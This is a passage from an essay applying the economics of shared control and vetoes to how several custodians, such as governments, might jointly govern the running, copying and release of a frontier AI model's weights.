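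This suggests that one operator should be able to run and improve the model without asking anyone, but should need the other custodians' consent to copy or release the weights. Meyersson Milgrom, Milgrom and Singh (2022), in *When Should Control Be Shared?*, observe a similar division in companies, where managers usually keep broad rights while lenders, workers and shareholders can veto particular kinds of decision. For example, a lender may have to approve the sale of a factory but not product prices. In their model, a veto is useful where managers might gain at someone else's expense, and harmful where managers already have reason to choose well. An operator usually has good reason to serve customers well, but it may gain from a release that harms others.

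Suppose A is the operator in the two-custodian example. A keeps the whole of each extra dollar, as a sole owner would, only if it can take the model to another data centre after a quarrel with B. The total is then 175. But moving the model means copying its weights, and if B can veto that, A is back to a half share and the total is 150. The custodians would therefore have to approve several secure data centres in advance and let the operator move the model among them freely.

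They could also give both custodians access to the model. If each could run it on secure hardware without being able to read the weights, both could have the incentives that come with having a copy, and the total could reach 200. But partners who can each continue alone have less reason to share know-how.

The veto over release still allows some hold-up. A bank or a defence ministry may insist on its own copy of the weights, and the operator would need consent to sell it one. If a fraction ρ of the value of A's work depends on such sales and A must share that part equally with B, A's marginal share is 1 − ρ/2. If nine custodians must all agree and share that part equally, A's marginal share is 1 − 8ρ/9. The table shows how much A's investment adds to the total, net of its cost.

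| Part of the value that needs consent | A's investment adds, two custodians | A's investment adds, nine custodians |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 99 | 97 |
| 50% | 94 | 80 |
| 100% | 75 | 21 |

A veto over release therefore costs the operator little if it earns most of its money by running the model, even if many custodians hold one. It costs a lot for a company whose business is selling copies. There is some evidence from lending that people charge for this kind of consent. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues cite a 1993 study of companies that broke a condition of their loans. Most got a waiver but paid substantially higher interest and fees for it.

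Custodians could agree in advance how to divide the revenue from licensed copies, or forbid payment for consent. A ban on such payments wouldn't fully restore the operator's incentive to invest if the operator expected some refusals. An operator that expected refusal half the time would invest as if it had to give up half the revenue.

This division of rights has two larger weaknesses. First, other custodians who adapt the model for their own use depend on the operator, which can charge them for access after they have invested. The contract would need to guarantee them access at a set price. Second, the operator can do harm by running the model. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues point out that a manager who is free to choose projects might prepare a harmful one to be paid to drop it. American courts discourage such threats through the duty of good faith, but no comparable court has authority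 over nine governments. If the operator were the United States, a veto over copying and release would do little to reduce the danger that worries MacAskill most. The other founders would also need some power to stop the model from running.

### A veto that someone can buy

Options and buyouts improve the incentive to invest by letting a custodian give up its veto for money. This is a problem if the veto exists to protect outsiders, because they have no part in the sale.

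A takeover could be cheap under Maskin and Tirole's contract. Suppose the tax is $30 million and A wants sole control for reasons unrelated to profit. A can invest $99 million instead of $100 million. If B wins the draw and cares only about money, it will sell because it gains slightly from the sale. A then has sole control and is only about $30 million poorer than if it had invested fully, which a government would consider a low price for having a superintelligent model to itself.

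B might refuse to sell because it fears what A would do. But if A knows that B will never sell, the option no longer gives A a reason to invest more. If neither custodian would sell, both go back to investing 25 and the total returns to 150.

A non-transferable veto avoids this and has some economic advantages. Gattai and Natale describe a model in which a sole owner can threaten to sell the asset to an outsider who contributes nothing but would still take a share. This threat can reduce the partner's share from a half to a third. Under joint control, neither party can sell alone, so the threat is not credible. They also cite a 2005 paper by Gans in which outsiders outbid productive partners for control. Outsiders will pay more because they get a share of the gain only if they own the asset, while a productive partner gets a share either way.

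A ban on transfers is hard to enforce, however, because a custodian that can't sell its key can still agree to use it as someone else directs. Nöldeke and Schmidt's notary wouldn't help either, because the notary only stops one party from acting alone. If all the custodians want to change the contract, the notary lets them. Protecting outsiders requires blocking some changes that all the custodians want, so any change to the veto would need approval from someone who represents the outsiders and is barred from accepting payment.

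The custodians can limit the loss of investment by making only some of the rights saleable. They could trade the rights to run the model and receive its income, or options on those rights, while the current holders keep the veto over release. If copies bring in little revenue, this restores most of the lost investment. It is less suitable when the danger comes from who runs the model, because selling the right to run it could then be as harmful as a release.

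### Time limits and deadlock

A time limit can make a veto over running the model much less harmful to investment. Suppose A operates a model that earns its money over 180 days, and B can pause it for at most 14 of them. B can then threaten only about 8% of the revenue. Even if A has to give up half of that, its marginal share is still about 96%, and the loss of investment is negligible. The limit has to apply to the total length of all pauses, or B could call another when the first ran out.

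For release decisions, the default when the custodians' deadline passes matters more than the length of the deadline. If silence counts as consent, a custodian that is slow to test a model may permit a release it can never undo. The weights should therefore stay locked unless the custodians actively approve. It may be reasonable to end the veto itself once anyone can download an equally capable model, but an expiry date fixed at the start could discourage partners from sharing know-how. Meyersson Milgrom and colleagues note that venture capital investors often lose some control if the company does well. That would be a strange rule for a frontier model, because a more capable model is usually more dangerous to release.

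Venture capital contracts sometimes also require arbitration when the parties are deadlocked. This seems useful for disputes about prices, repairs or computing time, where a wrong decision does limited harm. Gattai and Natale describe a 2009 model by Annen in which arbitration over a jointly owned asset becomes a contest. Partners who expect arbitration invest more beforehand to show that they will fight for the asset. Two governments might instead spend the money on lawyers and lobbying.

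An arbitrator who can overrule a refusal to release the weights takes away the veto. The decision then rests with one person or panel, and the side that wants the release has an incentive to influence them. Having no tie-breaker is safer, because the weights stay locked unless the custodians agree to release them.
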